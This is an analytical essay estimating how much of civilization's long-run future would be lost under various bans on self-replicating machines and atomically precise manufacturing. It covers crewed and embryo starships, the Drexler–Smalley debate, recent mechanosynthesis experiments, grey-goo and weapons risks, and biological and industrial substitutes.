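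The lack of visible activity in other galaxies is separate evidence. If slow probes had filled a galaxy, its light would reach Earth long before they did, though probes moving at almost the speed of light would give little warning. But Armstrong and Sandberg think that settling the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, and Ellery notes that nobody has mapped the solar system in enough detail to rule out dormant probes.

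People deciding whether to ban self-replicating machines can largely set aside the possibility that such machines are impossible, because in that case a ban would neither lose nor prevent anything. The break-even probability matters only if the machines can be built, so doubts like Marinko's are not a reason to think that a ban would lose little.

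## Settling space without self-replicating machines

The loss from a ban on self-replicating machines would depend on what the ban covers. A narrow ban would forbid replicators no bigger than a bacterium, which might multiply out of control in soil or seawater. A broader ban would forbid any machine or factory that can copy itself without people, including von Neumann probes of every size. The broadest would forbid any industry that can reproduce its own means of production, even one that people run. Only the broadest ban would keep civilization from spreading to the stars, and it would also outlaw ordinary economic growth.

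An economy can reproduce itself even if none of its machines can. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a factory whose specialized machines can't copy themselves individually but together make every part of every machine in the factory, so it can keep expanding. Mines, steelworks and machine-tool shops supply one another in much the same way today, with people doing the work in between. A starship carrying settlers and a factory would take this arrangement to another star. Armstrong and Sandberg count such a ship as a von Neumann probe, but a ban on unattended replication would allow it because the factory would stop if the people left.

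Read literally, a ban on self-expanding industry would end industry altogether. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, an assessment of space settlement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, writes the balance for a settlement's equipment as

dK/dt = P − δK,

where K is the stock of working equipment, P is the new equipment added each year, and δ is the fraction that wears out beyond repair. If no industry may make its own machinery, P falls to zero. At a δ of 5 percent a year, which Turyshev assumes for a power plant, only 1 percent of the stock would be left after 92 years. Farming would have to stop as well, since crops and livestock are replicators too. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls civilization "utterly dependent on self-replication technologies". A workable version would let people replace what wears out but never add to the total, which amounts to a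 permanent end to industrial growth.

### Fixed industry and growing industry

People now use about 20 trillion watts. Taking Mercury apart for a Dyson swarm would require at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules to overcome the planet's gravity. Even if all the energy people use today went to the job, it would take almost 3 billion years, longer than Earth will stay habitable. If energy use grew by 1 percent a year, cumulative use would reach the required amount in about 1,700 years, and the rate of use would match the Sun's entire output after about 3,100 years. Nearly all of that growth would have to happen in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth.

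Suppose instead that people finished the swarm and then gave up growth. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the swarm could send a pair of 500-tonne payloads to each of 116 million galaxies in 938 years. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, enough to repeat this 5.3 million times. But a large galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so only about one star in 20,000 would ever receive a payload. Even this is an overestimate, because it ignores the shortage of nuclear fuel for so many launches and the galaxies that become unreachable in the meantime. And 500 tonnes of equipment, with no means of adding to it, would never support anything like ten billion people at each star.

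Simulations of robotic exploration show the same contrast. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) compares a civilization that builds an ordinary probe every ten years with one that launches a single self-copying probe, whose copies each take at least 500 years to build. For the nearest thousand stars or so, out to about 100 light years, the ordinary probes return more reports. Beyond a million stars, or about 1,000 light years, the self-copying probes do better even if each ordinary probe visits one star after another indefinitely. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), a single powered probe needs about 10 billion years to explore 200,000 stars, while self-copying probes need 5 to 10 million years.

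### Giving up only microscopic replicators

A ban on microscopic replicators would hardly affect settlement if larger ones work. Replacing Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator with a 500-tonne one increases the time needed for the launches from hours to at most 11,400 years. At Ord's rate of loss, that delay puts about two in a million reachable galaxies out of reach. This gives a retained share of 0.999998 and a break-even probability of about two in a million.

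We might not lose much on Earth either by giving up self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) argued that non-replicating systems are simpler and more efficient for molecular manufacturing.

The wording of such a ban could matter more than its purpose. Around 2000, nanotechnology researchers wrote the Foresight Guidelines, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. The guidelines recommend that artificial replicators be incapable of copying themselves "in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Suggested safeguards include making them depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. This rule makes sense on Earth, but an asteroid orbiting another star is also a natural, uncontrolled environment, and nobody is there to supply the missing ingredient. Taken literally, the rule would forbid interstellar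 replicators of every size. An exception for lifeless worlds would avoid most of that loss.

If cell-sized machines turn out to be the only ones that can make all their own parts, this narrow ban would have the same effect as a ban on unattended replication, and people would have to go to space themselves.

### Crews in place of probes

A settlement of ten thousand people that grew by 1 percent a year would reach ten billion after about 1,400 years. Suppose the settlers then sent ships to stars ten light years further on, at 1 percent of the speed of light. Each trip would take 1,000 years, so settlement would advance ten light years every 2,400 years. Crossing the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, would take 10,000 such steps, or 24 million years. About 0.5 percent of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach in that time.

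The result doesn't depend much on how fast each colony grows. If every colony waited 10,000 years before sending out new ships, crossing the galaxy would take 110 million years and the loss would be about 2 percent. Longer trips also speed up expansion, because colonists spend a smaller share of the time building. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) calculates that if probes travel 100 light years at a time and need 1,000 years to copy themselves, the frontier moves at 10/11 of their speed. Crewed ships could expand almost as fast, but each voyage would last 10,000 years.

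*HERITAGE* (2017), named after the simulation program it introduces, reports that the anthropologist John Moore recommended a crew of 150 to 180 for a 200-year space voyage. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, used the program to simulate a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri b, the nearest known planet outside the solar system. When women were allowed two children on average, a crew of 150 died out a tenth of the way there, and even a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1,300. The limit on children explains this more than crew size does, since some people are infertile or die young, and an average of two children can't replace everyone.

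Marin and Beluffi then made the birth rules depend on how full the ship was. It had room for 500 people. Women could have three children on average while it was less than 90 percent full, and nobody could conceive when it was fuller. With this rule, a starting crew of 98 succeeded in every run, despite a disaster in year 2,500 that killed 30 percent of the people aboard.

The figure of 98 is probably too low. In a closed population, everyone gradually becomes related, however carefully people choose partners. Turyshev gives the standard formula for average inbreeding after G generations with N breeding adults:

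F = 1 − (1 − 1/2N)^G.

The voyage lasts about 175 generations. Even if all 450 people aboard bred, the inbreeding coefficient F would reach about 18 percent, more than three times the 5 percent at which Marin and Beluffi say harmful effects begin. Their program may count only fairly recent shared ancestors. With 10,000 breeders, F would stay below 1 percent. On a 1,000-year trip, even 500 breeders would keep it under 3 percent. Frozen sperm and eggs could add more ancestors without adding passengers. Turyshev concludes that no single founding number fits every case.

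The need for workers, rather than genetics, may set the minimum population. By Turyshev's figures, keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so a ship with 200 such posts would need about 1,000 working adults. A settlement will eventually fail if it can't run a complete industrial economy, and nobody knows how few people could run one.

#### Keeping a ship alive

The most detailed recent designs come from Project Hyperion, a competition run by the Initiative for Interstellar Studies. Entrants had to design a ship that could support 1,000 people, give or take 500, on a 250-year journey and, according to Universe Today, show how it might reach a tenth of the speed of light. The winner, described in Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025), is a cylinder 58 kilometres long that would spin to provide gravity and take about 400 years to reach Proxima Centauri b at around 1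 percent of the speed of light. Its fusion engines don't exist, and the review points out that the designers could as easily have said the trip would take 4,000 years.

According to the same review, closed life support is as big a problem as propulsion. Soviet crews spent up to 180 days in a sealed habitat. Biosphere 2, an American experiment, had serious trouble with carbon dioxide and food production. Chinese volunteers managed about a year, though the reviewer couldn't confirm that their habitat was fully closed. *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships* (2019) finds that stored food would weigh millions of tonnes, so a crew can't simply bring its food.

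Small losses add up over a long trip. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of the water it collects. At that rate, by Turyshev's figures, 1,000 people would lose 29 tonnes of water and about 5 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Over 1,000 years the losses would total some 34,000 tonnes, which a large ship could carry. But with perfect recycling, trace contaminants would build up in the water unless the crew removed them.

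Wear is a more serious problem. A settlement of 1,000 that grows by 1 percent a year needs about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per person each year, mostly to replace what wears out. A ship's crew that only maintained its equipment would need somewhat less, but over a 1,000-year trip it would still have to remake more than a million tonnes of machinery.

That brings back the problem of closure. In Turyshev's model, an industry's growth rate is the share of output it reinvests, multiplied by its yearly output per unit of plant, minus the rate of wear. A plant that made its own mass every ten years, reinvested 60 percent of its output and lost 5 percent a year to wear would grow by 1 percent a year. This is a modest target, but an industry has to meet it for every essential kind of product. Marinko's doubts about furnace linings and microchips therefore apply to crewed factories too, although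 people can improvise repairs and invent substitutes.

Biology is also uncertain, because no mammal has gone through a complete life cycle in space. Turyshev describes female mice that became pregnant after returning from 42 days in orbit. Their daughters had fewer litters and pups, but the experiment can't separate the effects of radiation, weightlessness and the stress of launch. A starship could at least provide full gravity, since a habitat turning twice a minute needs a radius of only 224 metres. Turyshev judges that settlements that depend on Earth are a credible goal, but that nobody can yet say when a fully independent one will be possible.

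*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) argues that planets as hospitable as Earth may be extremely rare, and that the nearest could be so far away that moving a large population there is infeasible. This is a good objection to evacuating Earth, but a weaker one to settlement, which needs only a few thousand founders. They could live in rotating habitats built from asteroids.

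Readers of Centauri Dreams objected that the crew's descendants would never have agreed to the voyage and couldn't turn back, an ethical problem that engineering can't remove. Turyshev notes that adults who accept a risk cannot consent for their children. A civilization might decide on those grounds not to send crews, and it would then give up much more by banning unattended replication.

### The gaps between galaxies

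The discussion so far has covered one galaxy, but the long-run stakes depend on billions of them. At half the speed of light, a trip to Andromeda would last 4.3 million years for the crew. At 99 percent, when clocks aboard would run about seven times slower than on Earth, it would still last about 350,000 years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. A living crew would have to keep a farm, a hospital and a government working throughout, whereas a probe could switch almost everything off.

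The extra mass would matter less. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of thousands of tonnes for a crewed replicator looks low, since by Turyshev's figures one hectare of living space on Mars needs about 63,000 tonnes of shielding against cosmic rays. A 100,000-tonne ship would be 200 times as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's largest replicator. If there were enough fuel, launching the whole fleet would then take about 150,000 to 2.3 million years, depending on the type of rocket. The longest delay would put about one galaxy in 2,000 out of reach.

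Dust might force crews to travel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can fold up to expose only one square centimetre to the dust ahead. By their formula, a ship with a front of 100 square metres, flying to the farthest galaxies at 99 percent of light speed, would meet about 30 grains that each hit with the energy of roughly 200 tonnes of TNT. At half the speed of light, grains of the same size would hit with about one-fortieth of that energy.

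Slower ships reach fewer galaxies before cosmic expansion carries the rest out of reach. If ships never stopped, one travelling at 50 percent of light speed could reach 2.8 percent as many galaxies as one travelling at 99 percent, and one travelling at 80 percent could reach 18 percent as many. Crews, like probes, could go farther by stopping to build new ships. Their range would then be proportional to their speed, and the number of galaxies they could reach would be proportional to the cube of their speed. Compared with replicators that also stopped and travelled at 99 percent of light speed, crews would reach 13 percent as many galaxies at half the speed of light, 0.1 percent as many at a tenth, and a millionth as many at a hundredth.

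The most promising way to handle the long voyage is an embryo ship, which would carry frozen embryos and machines to raise them on arrival. The technology is at a very early stage. Freeze-dried mouse sperm kept on the space station for almost six years later produced offspring on Earth, but a trip to Andromeda at half the speed of light would last about 700,000 times as long. Ships might instead carry genomes as error-corrected data and build the first cells after landing. This should be possible if, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, people can eventually reproduce anything found in nature.

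An embryo ship would also come close to breaking the ban. Its robots would have to mine, build a habitat, run artificial wombs and raise children without adult help. Machines that could do this would almost be able to copy themselves, and the only barrier might be a lock that required a person's approval. With such a lock, a civilization could keep most of the value of replicators, but also much of the danger.

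If nothing could keep working for millions of years, replicating probes would also be confined to the Milky Way. The only loss from banning them would then come from slower settlement, and the retained share would be about 0.995.

### Factory ships

A reader of Marinko's article suggested another design: large factory ships that travel from star to star, using local materials to build probes that can't copy themselves. In simulations, small fleets of such probes are slow. In *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009), four probes take about 12 billion years to explore a quarter of the galaxy, and eight take about 3 billion. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* simulates 200 host craft with eight smaller probes each, and still concludes that self-replicating probes would be much faster.

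A civilization with a growing industry at home could build far more ships. If each factory ship needs 1,100 years per star, 1,000 for the trip and 100 for its work, ten million ships could visit all 100 billion stars in about 11 million years. At a million tonnes each, the fleet would weigh about a thirty-millionth as much as Mercury, and accelerating it to 1 percent of light speed would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about two minutes. The 2009 simulations also led to the suggestion that a large fleet of ordinary probes might be preferable to self-replicating ones, because it could explore about as quickly with less risk.

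The difficulty is that each ship would have to work for 11 million years, so it would need to replace nearly all its parts many times over. But a factory that can make all its own parts can also make a second factory by putting the new parts into a new hull instead of the old one. A ban that allowed complete self-repair would therefore leave machines that could replicate if given a single new instruction. If the ban allowed only partial repair, each ship would stop working when it ran out of the parts it couldn't make, and people at settled stars would have to build replacements.

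Exploration is also easier than settlement. A probe can observe a star with a few tonnes of equipment, but ten billion people need an industry that grows. A ban on unattended replication would still let factory ships build the first habitats and leave the rest to settlers or people raised from embryos. Under a ban on self-expanding industry, the ships could leave behind only things that eventually wear out.

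### The retained share for each ban

The table compares each route with replicating probes that travel at 99 percent of light speed. It assumes that ships carrying people weigh 100,000 tonnes and that, unless noted, crews or embryos can survive the trip.

| What civilization gives up | How it spreads instead | Retained share | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microscopic replicators | 500-tonne replicators | 0.999998 | 0.0002% |
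| Unattended replication | Crews or embryos at 99% of light speed | about 0.9998 | 0.02% |
| Unattended replication | The same at 50%, stopping to build new ships | 0.13 | 87% |
| Unattended replication | The same at 10% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Unattended replication | Crews that never leave the Milky Way | about 2 × 10^-10 | almost 100% |
| Self-expanding industry, after building a Dyson swarm | One payload per star, from the Sun alone | below 0.00005 | above 99.995% |
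| Self-expanding industry, starting today | Nothing leaves the solar system in any quantity | at most 10^-13 | almost 100% |

The long-run cost of banning unattended replication depends almost entirely on whether people can travel between galaxies in some form, and how fast. Someone who gives this a 50 percent chance and expects ships to reach half the speed of light would use a retained share of about 0.065, which makes the break-even probability 93 percent. If they expected ships to reach 99 percent of light speed, the break-even probability would fall to about 50 percent. Someone who cares only about settling the Milky Way can ignore intergalactic travel, since crews would keep about 99.5 percent of the value.

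These figures support a narrow ban on microscopic replicators. Most proposals respond to the fear that tiny machines will escape and consume the biosphere, and this ban addresses that fear directly. If larger replicators work, even a one-in-100,000 chance of such a disaster would justify giving up microscopic ones. The same risk wouldn't justify a ban on unattended replication in any row of the table, and it falls far short of justifying an end to industrial growth.

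## Atomically precise manufacturing and what it would make possible

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would build things by guiding molecules into place, and microscopic replicators are one possible product. Drexler introduced the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described tiny mobile "assemblers", and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler had moved on from assemblers to stationary factories by the second book, according to the Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*. A ban on APM would therefore give up much more than microscopic replicators, including very strong materials and very efficient computers.

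Nobody can do APM yet. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* doesn't count carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into planned shapes) or scanning tunnelling microscopes as APM, because none of them allows programmable manufacture of large structures. Drexler also claims less for APM than many people suppose. He told Open Philanthropy, a foundation that investigated the subject, that APM doesn't include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

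### From single molecules to finished products

In a flask, molecules collide at random, and chemists control the result by choosing the ingredients and conditions. In APM, a machine would hold a reactive molecule at the tip of an arm and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, with nothing else nearby for it to react with. Part of the molecule would bond to the workpiece and break off from the tip when the arm pulled away. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.

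The main difficulty is that heat makes everything on this scale vibrate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the arm Drexler designed to cope with this, which has 49 parts and about 4 million atoms and is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide. The typical displacement of a springy object is

σ = √(kT/s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre has a σ of 0.013 nanometres. To hit the wrong atom, it might have to stray by 0.1 nanometres, most of the distance between two neighbouring carbon atoms. That is almost eight times σ, and the chance of straying that far in a given direction is about 4 × 10^-15. Drexler's calculations give an error rate of around 10^-15. An arm half as stiff would go wrong about 2 × 10^-8 of the time, five million times as often.

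The arm would perform about a million operations a second. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper on how such machines could make large products, points out that a single device placing a million atoms a second would need over a billion years to build a gram. To make a kilogram of diamond in an hour, one atom per operation, a factory would need about 1.4 × 10^16 arms working at once, but they would weigh only two or three grams in total, including their supports.

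The arms would make small parts, larger machines would join these into bigger parts, and so on up to the finished product. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's factory would turn a solution of small organic molecules into a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour. The factory could produce this much because small machines work quickly. If an arm is a millionth as long and its tip moves at the same speed, it finishes each movement in a millionth of the time.

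| Capability | Figure in *Nanosystems* |
| --- | --- |
| Precision of placement | about 0.1 nanometres |
| Speed of each arm | about a million operations per second |
| Error rate | about one in 10^15 operations |
| Productivity | about 1 kilogram per hour from a desktop factory |
| Strength of materials | over 50 billion pascals, roughly 25 times that of high-strength steel |
| Computing | 10^16 instructions per second per watt |

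Even one error in 10^15 would leave tens of billions of misplaced atoms in a kilogram of product, so large products would need designs that still work when some parts fail. Smaller machines could tolerate much higher error rates. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Drexler's minimal assembler, with about 20 million atoms, could work with an error rate of 10^-8. At one operation per atom, about one copy in five would contain a mistake.

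### Unique, better or merely sooner

The long-run loss from giving up atomically precise manufacturing (APM) depends on whether APM would do things that no other technology can, do the same things better than other technologies, or only do them sooner.

Fast industrial growth mostly means getting things done sooner. If a one-kilogram factory could copy itself every hour, and each copy could do the same, together they would match the mass of Mercury in a little over three days, assuming energy supply and waste heat set no limit. NASA's 1980 lunar factory, doubling once a year from a 100-tonne seed, would take about 62 years to reach the same mass. At Ord's rate of loss, about one in 80 million of the galaxies now reachable would become unreachable in those 62 years.

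A replicator weighing a few grams is closer to being unique to APM. Bacteria and seeds are small replicators, but they can't make general machinery out of metal or diamond. In space, though, much heavier replicators could do the same work with little delay.

Repairing cells molecule by molecule may also require APM. Living cells already repair some damage, and drugs can help them, but this doesn't work in tissue whose cells have stopped working. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article about repairing people preserved by freezing after death, acknowledges that detailed proposals for molecular repair remain largely theoretical. Success could matter enormously to those people but would add very little to a total of 10^30 future lives.

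Computers already exist without APM, which would only make them better, but this improvement could still account for the largest loss. If starlight limits how much a civilization can compute, the number of digital minds it can run is proportional to how much computing it gets from each joule. If computers made with APM performed 10^16 instructions per second per watt, the 10^17 operations per second that Bostrom allows for a mind would take about 10 watts, counting one instruction as one operation. If the best computers made without APM needed 1,000 watts for the same work, a civilization without APM could run only 1 percent as many minds, and this disadvantage would be permanent, unlike that of slow growth.

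### Smalley's objections

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that atomically precise manufacturing was impossible. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". In his view, a machine would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and they would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

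Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do, and each molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. The letter led to an exchange with Smalley, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

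Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, and that the chemistry of living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology needs.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, which would prevent most side reactions because a molecule would rarely meet anything except its target. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the molecules or the angle of approach, or choose something else to build. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably.

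Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design nobody had proposed. Smalley's doubt about the number of usable reactions was more serious. In 2003 neither of them could settle it, because hardly anyone had tried such reactions.

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, could make materials and moderately complex devices. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the share of good products eventually becomes negligible as the number of parts grows.

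The committee found that the arguments for more ambitious systems like Drexler's used accepted science, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket. Nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve, and the committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* calls the recommendations favourable, and they did favour experiments, but the committee did not endorse the figures in *Nanosystems*.

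### Mechanosynthesis in the laboratory

The most relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have advocated the technology for decades.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat sample. The tip can move atoms, but the arrangement of atoms at its point is hard to control, so its reactions are hard to repeat. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup by scattering tall molecules over the sample and using a probe with a flat, clean end made of crystalline silicon. Each molecule then acts as a tip that images the probe and can also react with it.

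The molecule is a cage of atoms standing on three legs. On top it carries two carbon atoms capped with iodine. The researchers use a voltage to remove the iodine, which exposes a very reactive carbon atom. Then they set the voltage to zero and bring the probe closer, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt, until a hydrogen atom moves from the silicon to the molecule. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

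In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule to add material. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to prepare a site, pressed the molecule against it and pulled the molecule away, leaving the pair of carbon atoms behind. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also attached new pairs to earlier ones, making four-carbon chains that nobody had reported before.

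In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon without preparing the sites. The molecule left its carbon behind only about half the time, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon, mainly by replacing the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which made a stronger bond. The redesigned molecule removed a silicon atom every time, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size.

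| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
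| The same, at a higher temperature | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These reactions use neither water nor enzymes, so Smalley was wrong that precise chemistry of this kind needed a liquid. The redesigned tool also supports Drexler's reply that engineers can change the reactants when a reaction goes wrong. But the list of reactions is still short, and a small change to the tool completely changed the result, so Smalley was right that the chemistry is delicate.

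The error rates remain far higher than Drexler's. At the measured rates, the four steps that build two neighbouring four-carbon chains would all succeed on the first try about 70 percent of the time. If each step succeeded 97 percent of the time, a hundred steps would all succeed only about 5 percent of the time. Even 163 successes in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 2 percent. The experiments also take place at extremely low temperatures, which reduce thermal vibration. At 4 K, the vibration in an arm of a given stiffness would be about one-ninth as large as at room temperature.

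The process is also very slow. The researchers take a new image after each attempted approach, and each molecule can deliver its carbon only once. Even at one transfer a minute, which is probably generous, and two atoms per transfer, placing as many atoms as Drexler's arm contains would take nearly four years. Someone deciding on a permanent ban has to ask whether these numbers can ever improve enough. The experiments have revealed no physical barrier to such improvement, but they are too far from Drexler's figures to test them.

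### Runaway replicators

The best-known argument for giving up APM is that it could lead to "grey goo", runaway replicators that consume the biosphere. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that a replicator able to feed on living matter would need at least 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. (By his account, Drexler's general-purpose factory would take about 1,000 seconds to make its own mass.) If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one such replicator could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

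Travel time would slow the spread of replicators. Drifting at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, although an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes. They might also run short of materials. Living things contain so little sulphur that some of Drexler's designs would take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves.

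Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas cites Drexler's estimate that mechanosynthesis would typically release about 100 million joules per kilogram of product. At that rate, replicators that converted all 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter would release 5 × 10^23 joules. An Earth 4 °C warmer would radiate about 10^16 extra watts, so it would take about 20 months to radiate that heat away. Faster replicators would heat the planet more, so people would notice them sooner.

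The 20-month estimate looks too long on Freitas's own assumptions. Drexler's figure is per kilogram of finished product, and Freitas says carbon-rich replicators could make up at most 23 percent of the original living mass, because there isn't enough carbon for more. On that basis, the heat could escape in under five months.

More importantly, this limit applies only if the replicators are to go unnoticed, and they could otherwise do their damage much faster. By Freitas's figures, if they heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take about 12 days. With a nearly perfect process that released a thousandth as much heat, it would take about 1,000 seconds, though Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

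Freitas concluded that people watching carefully could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. He also thought an accident was very unlikely, because building a replicator would take a long, deliberate effort. But the defences he proposed would use nanotechnology as advanced as the replicators, so a civilization that had given up APM would not have them if someone broke the ban.

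*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle, makes the related argument that attempts to block research on molecular nanotechnology would fail, and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. This is a good argument against a ban that many people could evade, but a much weaker one against a ban that inspectors could enforce. Today's experiments would be fairly easy to inspect because they need ultra-high vacuum, liquid helium and specially made molecules, but desktop factories would be much easier to hide.

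### Cheap weapons

According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler and others had decided by the early 1990s that deliberate misuse was a much greater danger than grey goo. A factory that could make complex machines from simple chemicals could also make weapons, and once it could copy itself, a shortage of factories would hardly limit production.

Energy would limit production. At 100 million joules per kilogram, a 10-kilowatt supply, enough for a large house, could produce about 9 kilograms a day, or 3 tonnes a year, enough for thousands of small armed drones. A government with a one-gigawatt power station could make over 800 tonnes a day. Governments could watch for unusual power use by large arms factories, but a small group's factory might look like any other household.

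This danger also makes restraint difficult. Drexler told Smalley that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament". If he is right, each government has a reason to build it first, even if all of them would be safer without it.

A ban on microscopic replicators would not prevent any of this, because a factory that cannot survive outdoors can still make weapons. Governments could instead require every factory to have a lock that blocks certain designs, but a factory able to copy itself might also be able to make a copy without the lock.

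## Substitutes for atomically precise manufacturing

A civilization that permanently banned APM would lose only what it couldn't get some other way. Cells already build things molecule by molecule, DNA folds into planned shapes, chip factories pattern silicon at the nanometre scale, and robots may one day build more robots. The table compares these with APM function by function. The figures for APM are Drexler's, most of them as listed in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024).

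| Function | APM | Substitute | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly to a programme | 1 million atoms a second per arm | About 300 a second per ribosome | 3,000 times |
| Accuracy | One error in 10^15 steps | One in 10^9, when cells copy DNA | 1 million times |
| Placing molecules | Within 0.1 nanometres | About 6 nanometres, with DNA | 60 times |
| Strong materials | 50 billion pascals | 2 billion, with steel | 25 times |
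| Data storage | Moles of bits per kilogram | About 6 moles, with DNA | None |
| Computing | 10^16 instructions per joule | 1.6 × 10^12 operations, with current AI chips | 6,000 times |
| Doubling of industry | Under 3 hours | 4 to 12 months, with robots | At least 1,000 times |

### Cells, proteins and DNA

Cells come closest to APM on price and growth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the eventual cost of molecular products as low as $1 to $1,000 a kilogram, about the same as wood, wheat and other things that grow. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, faster than Drexler's factories would.

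The ribosome, the part of a cell that follows a programme, builds much more slowly than the arms Drexler proposed. It reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into proteins, adding about 20 a second in bacteria. Each amino acid contains some 16 atoms, so the ribosome adds roughly 320 atoms a second. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints a passage in which Drexler observed that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, the rate he proposed for his arms, but an enzyme only repeats a single reaction.

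AI is making proteins easier to design. Specialized models can already design new proteins that bind to chosen target molecules in laboratory tests. Designing such a protein is much easier than building a machine, but binding is useful in medicine, where proteins and engineered cells are the best replacements for APM because they already work in water at body temperature.

The Foresight Institute calls biological materials relatively weak and perishable, because their molecules keep their shape only within a limited range of temperatures. Cells can make harder materials indirectly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of bone, for which ribosomes make enzymes that help turn calcium and phosphorus into a hard mineral. But bone breaks at about 150 million pascals, a thirteenth of the strength of good steel.

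Steel is strong enough for settling space. A spinning ring with Earth's gravity at its rim can have a radius of at most

R = S/(ρg),

where S is the strength of the material, ρ its density and g the acceleration of gravity. High-strength steel allows about 26 kilometres and Drexler's diamond-like materials about 1,450, before any safety margin. A habitat turning twice a minute needs only 224 metres, so a civilization without APM could house just as many people in smaller habitats.

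DNA offers more control over shape than proteins do. *Molecular Manufacturing* describes how Nadrian Seeman's laboratory at New York University built both a cube of branched DNA, with edges two turns of the double helix long, and a two-legged strand that can walk along larger molecules. But DNA structures are floppy, and they can hold other molecules only at points several nanometres apart.

For storing data, however, DNA is already as compact as APM is expected to be. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a hypothetical one-kilogram memory that holds moles of bits, a mole being about 6 × 10^23. A kilogram of single-stranded DNA contains about three moles of letters, each of which can store two bits. But DNA takes far longer to read and write than electronic memory.

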